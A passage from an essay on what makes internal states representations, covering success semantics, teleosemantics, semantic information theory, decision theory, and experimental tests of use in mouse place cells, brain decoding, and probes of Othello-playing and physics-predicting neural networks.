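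- A belief is true in the situation that would be enough for the actions it causes to fulfil the desires behind them.
- A desire is for whatever its actions are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

These two principles alone do little to determine what an agent wants and believes. Suppose the forager walks to a tree in the north. It may want figs and believe there are figs there, or want shade and believe there is shade there. Both interpretations satisfy both principles.

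Whyte avoided the circularity by defining some desires without mentioning beliefs. Getting what we want usually ends the desire and makes us more likely to act the same way the next time we have it. If eating figs ends the state that sent the forager north, and the forager goes north again when the state returns, then the state is a desire for figs. The reinforcement matters because a desire can end without being satisfied. Sour milk may end someone's hunger by putting them off food, but it won't encourage them to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

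Whyte noticed that this rule can pick out the wrong thing. Someone who wants real cherries may be equally satisfied by imitation ones if they can't taste the difference. He therefore added that the thing desired must still satisfy the person however much their perception improves. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the person wants. We could count every finer discrimination as an improvement, but someone who learned to taste tiny differences in acidity might start to want different cherries. The rule works better for simple urges, such as wanting a sweet taste, because the taste ends the urge whatever the person believes about the fruit.

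Chandler argues that even if we know what some desires are for, Whyte can't use them to work out what the others are for. Suppose one of the forager's internal states makes it eat a fruit when it is hungry, and drop the fruit into a pit when some other motive is active. We know that hunger is for food. If the other motive is a desire to store food, the state means "edible", but if it is a desire to collect red dye, the state has to mean "edible and red", because only this guarantees success for both motives. So we need to know what the other motive is for before we can interpret the state, but Whyte wanted to use the state to work out what the motive is for. And if the state had worked only with hunger, we couldn't have used it to learn about any other motive.

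This is a good objection to assigning contents one at a time. We could instead look for a single assignment that fits everything the forager does. For example, if it never drops a green edible fruit into the pit, it probably isn't storing food. That makes the problem more like solving x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 together, though the forager's behaviour may not be varied enough to leave only one solution.

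Uncertainty causes further trouble. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. She accepts a bet that pays her $500 if the claim is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action succeeds if the claim is false, but she doesn't believe it is. To understand her choice, we need to know how confident she is in the claim and how much she wants each outcome.

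### Can truth explain success?

Teleosemantics doesn't depend on desires to supply the goal, because natural selection determines what a consumer's behaviour is for. But the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea have accused it of making explanations circular. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets out their argument in steps:

1. Standard teleosemantics explains what it is to have a true belief by appealing to the successful behaviour that such beliefs prompt.
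2. If successful behaviour explains true belief, true belief can't explain successful behaviour.
3. So, according to standard teleosemantics, true belief can't explain successful behaviour.
4. But true beliefs do help to explain why behaviour succeeds.
5. So standard teleosemantics is false.

The argument resembles a joke in a play by Molière, in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This only repeats that opium puts people to sleep. Similarly, if a dance means "nectar at 740 metres" because bees that fly 740 metres after it succeed when there is nectar there, then saying that the bees succeeded because the dance was true seems empty.

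Shea grants that the explanation isn't quite empty, since it rules out luck and help from another animal. But he thinks it only groups the present success with similar past ones and doesn't show why acting on true representations works.

Shea's remedy, in a 2007 paper, was infotel-semantics, which adds a condition about information to the usual ones about producers, consumers and success. A representation R of a condition C must carry correlational information about C, meaning that within some region, and for some natural reason, C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't. The evolutionary explanation of why the system exists must also mention that R carried this information. The deer's jumpy alarm, for example, meets the correlation requirement because the chance of a predator is about 9% when the alarm goes off and about 0.01% when it doesn't. Since we can define this correlation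 without mentioning success, Shea hoped it would make the explanation of success informative.

Artiga doubts that such a weak correlation can do this. The low calls of fin whales correlate with the breeding season, the presence of a male, seasonal migration and the absence of sea ice. Worse, a signal can carry information about both success and disaster. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and a predatory species, *Photuris versicolor*, imitates the flash to lure and eat the males. When a male sees the flash, his brain state correlates with the presence of both a willing mate and a predator.

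Correlational information also can't explain why a deer succeeded on one occasion and not on another. The correlation belongs to the type of alarm, so a false alarm carries the same correlational information as a true one.

Artiga also argues that Shea's condition would leave some new messages without content. Suppose a bee performs a dance that no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar at the place it indicates. The dance has never occurred together with nectar at that place, so it carries no correlational information about nectar there and can't count as a false message under infotel-semantics. Shea's definition, as Artiga presents it, requires the correlation for each type of representation, though we could instead attribute the correlation to the whole system of dances, as Millikan does with the function.

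Artiga defends the standard theory by arguing that past success can determine a state's content without making present success part of the definition. If the content depends on successes 1 to 100, using it to explain success 101 isn't circular. Explaining that a pill made someone sleep because it has the power to make people sleep is circular, since that power already covers the present case. Artiga compares this to the difference in biology between an adaptation and a trait that is adaptive now. An elephant's tusks are an adaptation because they helped its ancestors, but they may now be harmful because they attract ivory hunters. Calling them an adaptation therefore doesn't imply that they will help this elephant.

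New messages strengthen this defence, because if no bee has danced for a particular spot before, calling the dance true can't merely place it among past dances for that spot. Artiga adds that truth involves more than having a content. A dance that means there is nectar at a place is true if there is nectar there, and that is a fact about the flowers, not about selection. Standard teleosemantics also requires a producer and a consumer that evolved to cooperate, so attributing content means claiming much more than that a behaviour tends to succeed.

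Artiga's reply removes the circle, because past and present successes are different events. There is still a weaker worry that past successes don't help explain present ones. Bees that fly 740 metres find nectar because there is nectar 740 metres away, whatever happened to their ancestors. Some theories define content by causal connections with the world, and *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* similarly argues that these connections are irrelevant to explaining practical success. On the other side, *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues against Godfrey-Smith that content can explain success even if the two are linked by definition. Millikan also replied to Shea that we can explain a behaviour's success by the truth of the representation behind it without mentioning natural information.

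If an experimenter moves the nectar from 740 metres to 400 after the dance, the bees will fail to find it, although the history of their dances is the same. Whether the dance matches the nectar's present position therefore explains whether they succeed. On the standard theory, the history explains why we should compare the dance with the position of the nectar rather than, say, that of the nearest tree.

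### Useful to whom?

Demski thinks that agency, meaning, purpose, belief and consciousness are defined in terms of one another, so anyone who tries to define one of them in purely physical terms ends up implicitly relying on another. If teleosemantics succeeds, he expects it to do so by treating evolution as an agent with goals rather than by deriving purpose from purposeless things. He doesn't regard this circularity as a defect, because any chain of definitions must loop back on itself, end in something unexplained, or continue forever.

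Demski starts from the intentional stance, the idea that something is an agent if it is useful to think of it as one. It must be useful to someone, presumably an observer with goals, but then we need to know what makes something an observer with goals. Demski compares this circularity to money, which is rational to accept because other people will accept it. He also compares consciousness to a beauty contest in which conscious beings decide whom to interpret as conscious, though he adds that their decisions aren't completely arbitrary.

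The comparison with money shows the problem with relying on the circle alone. A village that uses shells as money could have used beads, or no money at all, and each arrangement would have sustained itself. The same problem arises for two systems that each count as an observer only if the other finds it useful to treat it as one. We can consistently say that both are observers or that neither is, so the circle is vicious if we want to use it to determine which systems have goals.

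Dennett's idea of a real pattern offers a way to avoid circularity. Attributing a world-model to an agent can make the description of its choices much shorter, and the shorter description would exist even if nobody wrote it down. We still have to choose which behaviour to describe and in what language, but we can then compare the lengths of the descriptions without first deciding who has a mind.

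### Staying in existence

Perhaps a system's own continued existence can be the standard for what is useful to it. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that plays a necessary causal role in keeping the system in existence. They contrast it with syntactic information, which is any statistical correlation between the system and its environment.

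Suppose each bird in a large population hides food in one of two trees and remembers which. In winter, it has time to visit only one tree, and it dies if it chooses the wrong one. We can scramble the birds' information by moving them at random between forests. Each bird still has a memory and each forest still has hidden food, but the two now match only by chance. This replaces the joint probability p(x, y) of a bird's state x and its environment's state y with the product p(x)p(y).

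The value of the information is the loss of viability that the scrambling causes:

ΔV = V(p) − V(p̂)

V measures how well the system has maintained itself at some later time τ. The distribution p gives the probabilities of its states at τ if nobody interferes, and p̂ gives them after scrambling. If V is the chance that a bird is alive in spring, ΔV is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a rock, ΔV is close to zero, because rocks last about as long in one field as in another. Hurricanes also have a low ΔV over an hour if we swap them between similarly warm seas. ΔV can also be negative. A bird that always visited the wrong tree would do better with a scrambled memory, so its ΔV would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

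The amount of semantic information is the least information a system can keep about its environment, when the rest is scrambled, without any change in its viability. A system might have one bit about which of two places contains its food, and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival. Only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic, so its semantic efficiency is about 0.1%.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. The forager turns toward food that comes within its sensing distance R and collects any food within a shorter distance r. The researchers added noise to the direction it sensed, ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, and measured the foragers' average lifespan.

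A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a certain level the foragers' lives became much shorter. The information per detection at this threshold is

T = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

If r is half of R, a forager can misjudge the direction of food at the edge of its range by up to 30 degrees and still pass close enough to collect it. That accuracy takes about 2.6 bits per detection. If r is a tenth of R, the error can be only 5.7 degrees, and the forager needs about 5 bits. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel, and it was the same for several ways of searching.

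*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) takes this result to show that not all information is semantic. That is a reasonable reading, but the plateau isn't perfectly flat. Even a small error makes the forager's route slightly longer, so more precise sensing always helps a little. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so applied strictly, it would count this extra precision as semantic too. The threshold marks where the forager starts to miss food, and we have to decide to ignore the smaller losses. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible experiments on semantic information in synthetic cells and other physical systems.

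This approach only partly avoids an outside standard. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it comes from the dynamics of the system and its environment, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert had stressed that the scientist chooses the viability function. A forager's lifetime does follow from the dynamics, but only after we have decided that a forager without fuel counts as dead. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) likewise notes that if viability means being in one of a set of viable states, someone has to specify the set, and that the result depends on when we measure it.

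Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy as V, because a living thing can stay alive in only a tiny share of the arrangements its atoms could take. They admit that negative entropy doesn't track a system's identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They defend viability as a standard because it applies to any physical system, and because an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve its other goals. They also think it may eventually be possible to derive a viability function objectively.

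But some goals don't serve survival. The forager that sorts fruit for dye has a colour bit that is perfect for sorting but doesn't increase its viability. Chandler mentions the desires to be cremated and for one's distant descendants to prosper, which can be fulfilled only when the person no longer exists. A map that leads an undertaker to the right crematorium may be very useful for the dead person's goal, but it can't help that person stay alive.

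Honeybees usually die after stinging a large mammal. If a bee recognises a bear at the hive and stings it, the bee's information shortens its life and so has negative value, like that of a bacterium that swims away from food. Treating the whole colony as the system gives a more sensible answer. But someone who wants to be cremated needn't belong to any larger system that the cremation helps to survive.

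The theory also has trouble accounting for error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the semantic content of a state as the probabilities of different environments given that state, after removing the correlations that don't affect viability. The content of the deer's alarm would be something like "a 9% chance of a predator". A harmless rustle doesn't make this false, so the theory doesn't specify when an individual alarm misrepresents the world.

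*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) offers a more general measure, based on whether information has causal power, that doesn't give viability a primary role. This would include the dye-sorter's colour bit. But information can change what a system does without helping it, so a measure of causal power still needs a standard for judging what is useful.

### Getting beliefs and goals from choices

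Decision theory offers a way to work out beliefs and desires together, without defining either first. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey described how to infer both from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose a hiker wants a hot dinner and can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. One gives her dinner if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. If she is indifferent between the gambles and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

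We can now use the coin to measure her desires. We assign a value of 0 to getting nothing and 10 to dinner. If she is indifferent between a sandwich and a coin toss for dinner or nothing, the sandwich is worth 5 to her. If she is indifferent between a biscuit and a coin toss for the sandwich or nothing, the biscuit is worth 2.5. We then offer her a ticket that provides dinner if the footbridge has washed away and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent between the ticket and the biscuit, she must think there is a 2.5/10, or 25%, chance that the bridge has washed away.

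The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). For Savage, an act *f* assigns an outcome f(s) to each possible state of the world *s*. The agent ranks all such acts, and the ranking has to satisfy certain axioms. For example, if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those outcomes must not affect which act the agent prefers. Savage showed that such an agent ranks acts as if by their expected utility, which in a simple case with finitely many states is

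Σ P(s) u(f(s))

Only one set of probabilities P fits the ranking, and only one utility function u does, apart from the choice of its zero point and unit. So the agent's choices determine both its beliefs and its desires, even though these depend on each other here.

This uniqueness depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which we can't confirm from the choices. Suppose our forager chooses how to gather fruit before it knows whether the day will be wet or dry. Two interpretations explain its choices equally well.

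| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, if fruit is worth the same in all weather | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of one fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability, if fruit is worth more in the wet | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Value of one fruit | 2 | 2/3 |
| Probability × value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the product of probability and value affects the forager's choices. For example, a method that gathers three fruits on a wet day and none on a dry one is worth 1.5 under either interpretation, and a method that gathers one fruit in any weather is worth 1. We could choose any other probabilities, as long as neither is zero, and adjust the values to match. Savage's axioms don't exclude these alternatives, because the forager ranks every act the same way under all of them.

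The hiker's ticket has the same problem. If the bridge has washed away, she faces a long walk, and a hot dinner might be worth 20 to her instead of 10. Her indifference between the ticket and the biscuit would then mean she thinks the chance is only 12.5%. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage in 1971, with the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Money may mean much less to him if she dies, so his bets on her survival can depend on that as well as on how likely he thinks she is to survive. We could separate belief from value if the forager could choose between having a fruit on a wet day and having one on a dry day, but it can't choose the weather.

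These theorems also don't determine what a belief is about. When we offer the hiker a ticket that pays if the bridge has washed away, we assume she understands it that way. We can then infer from her choices how strongly she believes and wants things whose content we have already described. Her choices also have to be consistent enough to satisfy the axioms, and real people's choices often aren't.

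### Whose standard is it?

We can compare these two approaches with selection history and a stipulated standard, such as a distortion measure, by applying all four to the bee that stings a bear and the lightning copy that eats toxic fruit.

| Source of the standard | What we have to take as given | Is the bee's information useful? | Is the copy's edibility bit useful to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A boundary, a timescale and a viability function | Not to the bee, but to the colony | No, it is harmful |
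| Agent's choices | Options with known content, and consistent preferences | Yes, if the bee prefers to sting bears | Yes, if the copy wants toxic fruit |
| Selection history | A past that favoured some effects over others | Yes, if it helped earlier colonies to survive | No answer yet |
| Stipulation | Someone's choice of goal | Yes, if the goal is to defend the hive | Not as the copy uses it, if the goal is to eat well |

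Defining usefulness by selection history suits the bee and can explain how a trait fails to do its job. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that this definition depends on the past and doesn't apply to systems that natural selection didn't produce, such as synthetic organisms. Learning can supply a history for some of these systems, but not for the lightning copy at its first meal. If we define usefulness by persistence instead, we need no history and can say straight away that the copy is harming itself.

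The agent's choices are a better guide to a goal like cremation, since a person can pay for it now even though it won't help them survive. But they are a poor guide to malfunctions, because we could interpret the copy as wanting toxic fruit and correctly identifying it, or as wanting edible fruit and getting the two mixed up. If the copy could also choose to press a lever that gives it water only when a fruit is edible, its choices might show which fruits it takes to be edible. If an animal can only eat a fruit or leave it, we don't have enough evidence to decide between the two interpretations.

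The easiest way to avoid circularity is to stipulate the standard of usefulness. For example, the edibility bit is useful for eating well because of the fruits, the payoffs and the actions available to the forager, and we can check this without deciding what the forager wants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such a standard makes information meaningful to the scientist rather than to the system. They are right that a scientist chose the goal, but whether the bit helps achieve that goal is still a matter of fact.

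Stipulating a goal can't establish that it is the agent's own. For an ordinary hungry forager, several kinds of evidence suggest that the goal is to eat edible fruit. Eating such fruit keeps it alive, helped its ancestors reproduce, and explains what it chooses. The lightning copy has no ancestors, eats what harms it, and makes too few kinds of choice to show what it wants. We can say that its bit would help it eat well if the copy were wired differently, but we don't yet have grounds for saying that the copy is trying to eat well.

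## How can use be tested in brains and neural networks?

We may not know what the lightning copy is trying to do, but we can set a task, such as eating well, and ask which of its internal states it uses for it. Researchers study brains and neural networks in much the same way. They train a mouse to lick for sugar water, or a network to predict moves in a board game, and then look inside for the information that guides its behaviour.

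### What a decoder can read

The usual first step is decoding. A researcher records activity inside the system and trains a simple program, called a decoder (or usually a probe in work on neural networks), to guess some feature of the world from that activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe a typical experiment. People look at stripes that tilt one way or the other while a scanner measures activity in many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. With N voxels, each viewing becomes a point in an N-dimensional space. The decoder learns a flat boundary that separates the points for the two tilts, and the researchers test it on viewings they did not use for training. If it guesses better than chance, the activity carries information about the tilt.

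Many neuroscientists also take this as strong evidence that the activity represents the tilt. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) define representation by use. On their definition, a pattern of neural activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to other brain regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoder takes the place of those regions, but its success doesn't show that they extract the same information from the activity.

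Supporters of the dictum reply that a linear decoder is a realistic substitute, since a neuron could plausibly weight its inputs and add them up. But a linear decoder can exploit almost any difference in the data. Suppose each of 100 voxels indicates the correct tilt only 55% of the time, independently of the others. A decoder that takes a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, even if nothing in the brain combines those 100 signals.

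This is a practical problem even in the primary visual cortex, where researchers know a good deal about how neurons encode tilt. Ritchie and colleagues point out that nobody is sure why tilt can be decoded from scans of this area. The decoder may rely on an uneven sampling of neurons, a bias in how the area maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. In one study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, an area that specialises in motion. Decoders can also miss information. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that some face-sensitive areas strongly represent whose face the monkey is looking at, but a decoder couldn't recover this from scans.

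A decoder can also mislead us about the format of a representation. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The two formats differ, but decoding worked because they map onto each other systematically. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, by Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, raises four conceptual challenges to inferring representation from such analyses.

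### Erasing and rewriting

To find out whether a system uses the information it stores, we have to interfere with the system. We can erase a state and see whether performance suffers, or rewrite the state and see whether behaviour changes as we would expect from the new content. These tests can give different results, as an example with four foragers shows. Each forager stores a bit that correctly records whether a fruit is edible, so a decoder could read edibility from any of them. Each earns 0.5 per fruit before we interfere.

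| What the forager does with its stored bit | Payoff if we erase the bit | Payoff if we flip the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Eats when the bit reads "edible" | 0 | −0.5 |
| Does the same, but consults a spare copy if the bit is missing | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chooses by smell, but needs current from the store to move its jaws | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chooses by smell and ignores the store | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Erasing the bit doesn't harm the second forager, which uses the bit but has a spare. Erasing it stops the third forager from eating at all, even though that forager doesn't use the bit as information. Only flipping the bit distinguishes the two foragers that use it from the two that don't.

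Real experiments on removal face both problems. According to *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, animals need their place cells to find a hidden reward zone on a straight track. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. The two findings are compatible, because animals can also navigate by heading for landmarks or by keeping track of their own movements. So an animal may normally use its place cells even if it can cope without them. And if it gets lost without them, the reason could be that removing them also damaged abilities other than its map.

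### Making mice lick in the wrong place

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues carried out a rewriting experiment in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020). Mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel to move along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone about 160 to 179 cm along the track, stay there for three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the far wall. After about 17 training sessions, the mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

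The researchers had used viruses to add two genes to neurons in the hippocampus. One made active neurons glow, and the other made neurons fire in response to laser light. In the first 15 minutes of each session, they recorded about 600 neurons and identified the place cells among them. They then targeted one group: place cells for the reward zone, place cells for a zone near the start, or neurons that weren't place cells. For ten minutes, a laser stimulated that group for one second each time the mouse passed the 105 cm mark, roughly midway between the two zones.

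When the laser activated reward-zone cells, the mice licked more around the 105 cm mark, as they normally would in the reward zone, and less in the reward zone itself. When it activated start-zone cells, they ran past the reward zone more often than in the reward-cell sessions, as if they had further to go. Extra brain activity alone can't explain these results, because activating neurons that weren't place cells changed neither the mice's licking nor how long they spent beyond the reward zone, even though more neurons responded in those sessions.

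The effects came from very few cells, with only about 15 reward-zone cells responding to the laser on average. The mice licked more in sessions where more of these cells responded, but this correlation rests on 12 sessions and was only just statistically significant. The mice also seemed to learn from the stimulation. In later trials, they began to slow down before the 105 cm mark.

This is good evidence that place cells guide behaviour according to the places they encode, but part of the effect could have other explanations. Some of the reward-zone cells may have encoded the reward rather than the place. Robinson and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two kinds of cell, though they estimated that the laser activated only one or two reward cells on average. Stimulation also suppressed other place cells, so the laser weakened the signal for the true location as well as adding a false one.

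The experiment also tests only part of our definition of use. If success depends on the match between map and world, then changing the world to fit the altered map should restore success. The researchers could have tested this by moving the reward zone to 105 cm whenever they activated the reward-zone cells, so that the misplaced licks earned sugar water.

The experiment also doesn't show that the mice used relations among places to get answers they hadn't stored. Every mouse had practised on the same straight track, so it could have learned to stop and lick when one set of cells was active and to keep running when another was. Researchers could test this better in a maze. They could activate the cells for a junction other than the one the mouse is at, and see whether it takes the turn that would lead from that other junction to food, on a route it had never run.

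### Errors that a false representation would explain

Researchers can also study the mistakes that people and animals make, without interfering with their brains. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Williams and colleagues, who scanned people while they judged shapes. A decoder could read the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. But in the lateral occipital cortex, it could do so only when people answered correctly, which suggests that their answers depended on this area and not directly on the early ones.

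This doesn't show that the area misrepresented the shapes on the other trials. If it had, we would expect a clear pattern for the wrong shape, followed by the answer that matches it. A pattern that the decoder can't read may just be weak. More generally, correlations between activity and behaviour can mislead, because an area may carry information that closely tracks what the brain uses without being the source.

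Ritchie and colleagues suggest connecting brain activity to behaviour through a psychological model. For example, people tend to be slower to classify things near the boundary between two categories. If a decoder's boundary matches one people rely on, people should respond more slowly when their brain activity falls close to it. Two studies found this pattern. This result makes it more plausible that the activity has a usable format, but it is still a correlation.

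The philosopher Jacqueline Harding used similar considerations to say when a language model represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses her 2023 proposal, which has three criteria:

- **Information:** a pattern of activity in the model carries information about some property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can misrepresent the property.

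Harding proposed ways to test these criteria with probes and other tools for studying a network's internal workings. Suppose a language model must continue the phrase "the keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". A probe may show that some internal state records whether the subject is plural. If erasing this record makes the model choose at random, that is evidence that the model uses it. If we change the record to "singular" and the model writes "is", a false representation explains its mistake.

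*Representation in large language models* argues that we needn't require the possibility of misrepresentation before we call something a representation, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure on their own. The forager with crossed wires supports the claim about explanation, since it fails whenever its bit is right. But rewriting a state to make it false is still a valuable test, because it can distinguish a forager that reads a bit from one that only needs the bit's current.

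Another objection is that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes claims about representation less general. For instance, a model might use its record of plurals to choose verbs but not to answer questions about grammar. This is a problem if we want to say what the model represents overall, but less so for claims about use, because whether a process uses a state always depends on what the process is doing.

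### The network that learned Othello

Researchers were intervening on language models by 2021, when *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* introduced a method to probe and modify what a model encodes about the situation a text describes. In the best-known case, from 2023, Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and three others trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's discs. The network learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules.

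Li and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. They then altered the activity so that the probe would read a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on that board. This shift is evidence that the network used the board information to make its predictions, which decoding alone would not have shown.

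Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. If the network stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs", working out its colour requires comparing that label with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. A linear probe can't make that comparison, just as the forager's linear reader couldn't compare two bits. It would do badly at reading colour even though the network had a simple record of the board.

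In 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", separate rules of thumb rather than a coherent model of the game. This doesn't contradict the intervention results, because the network could work out the state of each square from patchy rules, and its later layers could still depend on the result. But if the rules are patchy, we shouldn't expect the record of the board to be reliable in unusual positions.

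### When the experimenter's map does the work

Interventions share a problem with nonlinear probes. To rewrite a network's record of something, researchers first need a map that identifies which aspect of its activity to change. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm will match almost any network.

Their language task shows how this can happen. Given "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", a network should answer "Ann". One possible algorithm stores only whether the giver was named first or second. If we replace this stored fact with the one from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm will answer "Ben". To test whether the network works the same way, researchers run it on both sentences. They use the map to convert the network's internal activity into new coordinates, swap some of them between the two runs, and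 convert the result back. The test succeeds if the network now answers "Ben".

Researchers train the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. A sufficiently powerful map can identify both sentences from the activity, compute the answer itself, and write back activity that produces that answer. This can work even if the network doesn't contain the stored fact. It requires little more than activity that still identifies the sentence and some activity that leads to each possible answer. Sutter and colleagues found fairly good matches even for two small trained networks that had never learned the task.

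One remedy is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. A map that had located a record of who was giving should have worked for any names. This resembles the rock whose states matched seven fruits but couldn't be used to predict the eighth. But the test isn't foolproof, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, even in networks with random weights.

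Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. As the network learned the task, the scores of linear maps followed its accuracy more closely, which suggests that they depend on something the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, so they may perform part of the task themselves.

The more a network encodes information nonlinearly, the more we miss by considering only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though they had found nonlinear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. That is some reason to rely on linear maps when studying language models. But researchers often look for linear representations,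 so they could easily miss others.

The mouse experiment largely avoids this problem. Robinson and colleagues chose which cells to activate based on where the cells had fired, before they saw what activating them would do. They didn't keep adjusting their choice to make the mice lick in the predicted place. Training a map to make a network's answers match an algorithm is close to making such adjustments.

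### Does the model carry over to new tasks?

A world-model should help a system with more than the task it has practised. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when it has little data. The researchers train an already trained network further on a few examples from a new task, then look at how it extrapolates to other cases. They repeat this with many artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the state of a proposed world-model.

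In Othello, for example, Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that generalises based on the board should give those sequences the same answer. Across many tasks, it should also often give different answers for different boards. The researchers scored networks on both criteria, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network.

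Their transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on giving the same answer for the same board. A network with the same design but no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71. The earlier training lowered the transformer's score for distinguishing different boards from 0.84 to 0.62. For Mamba, a newer kind of network, it raised the first score from 0.30 to 0.68 but lowered the second from 0.93 to 0.73.

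The networks may have scored lower on distinguishing boards because different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks were more likely to treat such boards as alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct boards, it often got some discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently kept just enough of the board to predict the next move. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves before each prediction, so it doesn't need to keep details that will matter only later.

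The best-known part of the study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (where 1 means no error). Johannes Kepler had also been able to predict orbits accurately, using geometric patterns such as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law of gravitation that applies to much else:

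F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on 1% of the forces in our own solar system and asked it to predict the rest. It did poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was

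F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This law doesn't include distance, and the force it gives varies by at most a factor of about 1.9. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A comparison model given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as direct inputs led to the correct law in every sample.

The network may have had no way to learn some of what it needed. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which Newton's formula requires. The researchers partly addressed this problem by giving the network the force at two points on each test orbit, so that it mainly had to learn how force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again found no sign of Newton's law.

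Despite these results, the network could still be using a model when it predicts orbits. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so each followed a fixed ellipse, and a network could predict its path from a model of ellipses without representing forces. The additional training also changes the network, and may not draw on a state that the network normally uses. Likewise, the Othello network may use its record of the board to find legal moves without relying on it when it learns something new.

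But the study does show that accurate prediction is poor evidence for a model that carries over to other tasks. Networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also learned new Othello tasks better, such as judging which player had more discs. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the method. Researchers have to propose a world-model before they can test for it, so a failure doesn't show which model the network has instead.

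Building more physics into a network can help. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, which recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network with his laws of motion built into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and argues that inductive biases guide which world-models transformers learn. If that is right, one network can learn a model of ellipses and another a model of forces from the same data, and we could not tell them apart by how well they predict the planets' paths.

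## When is the agent, and not just a part of it, the user?

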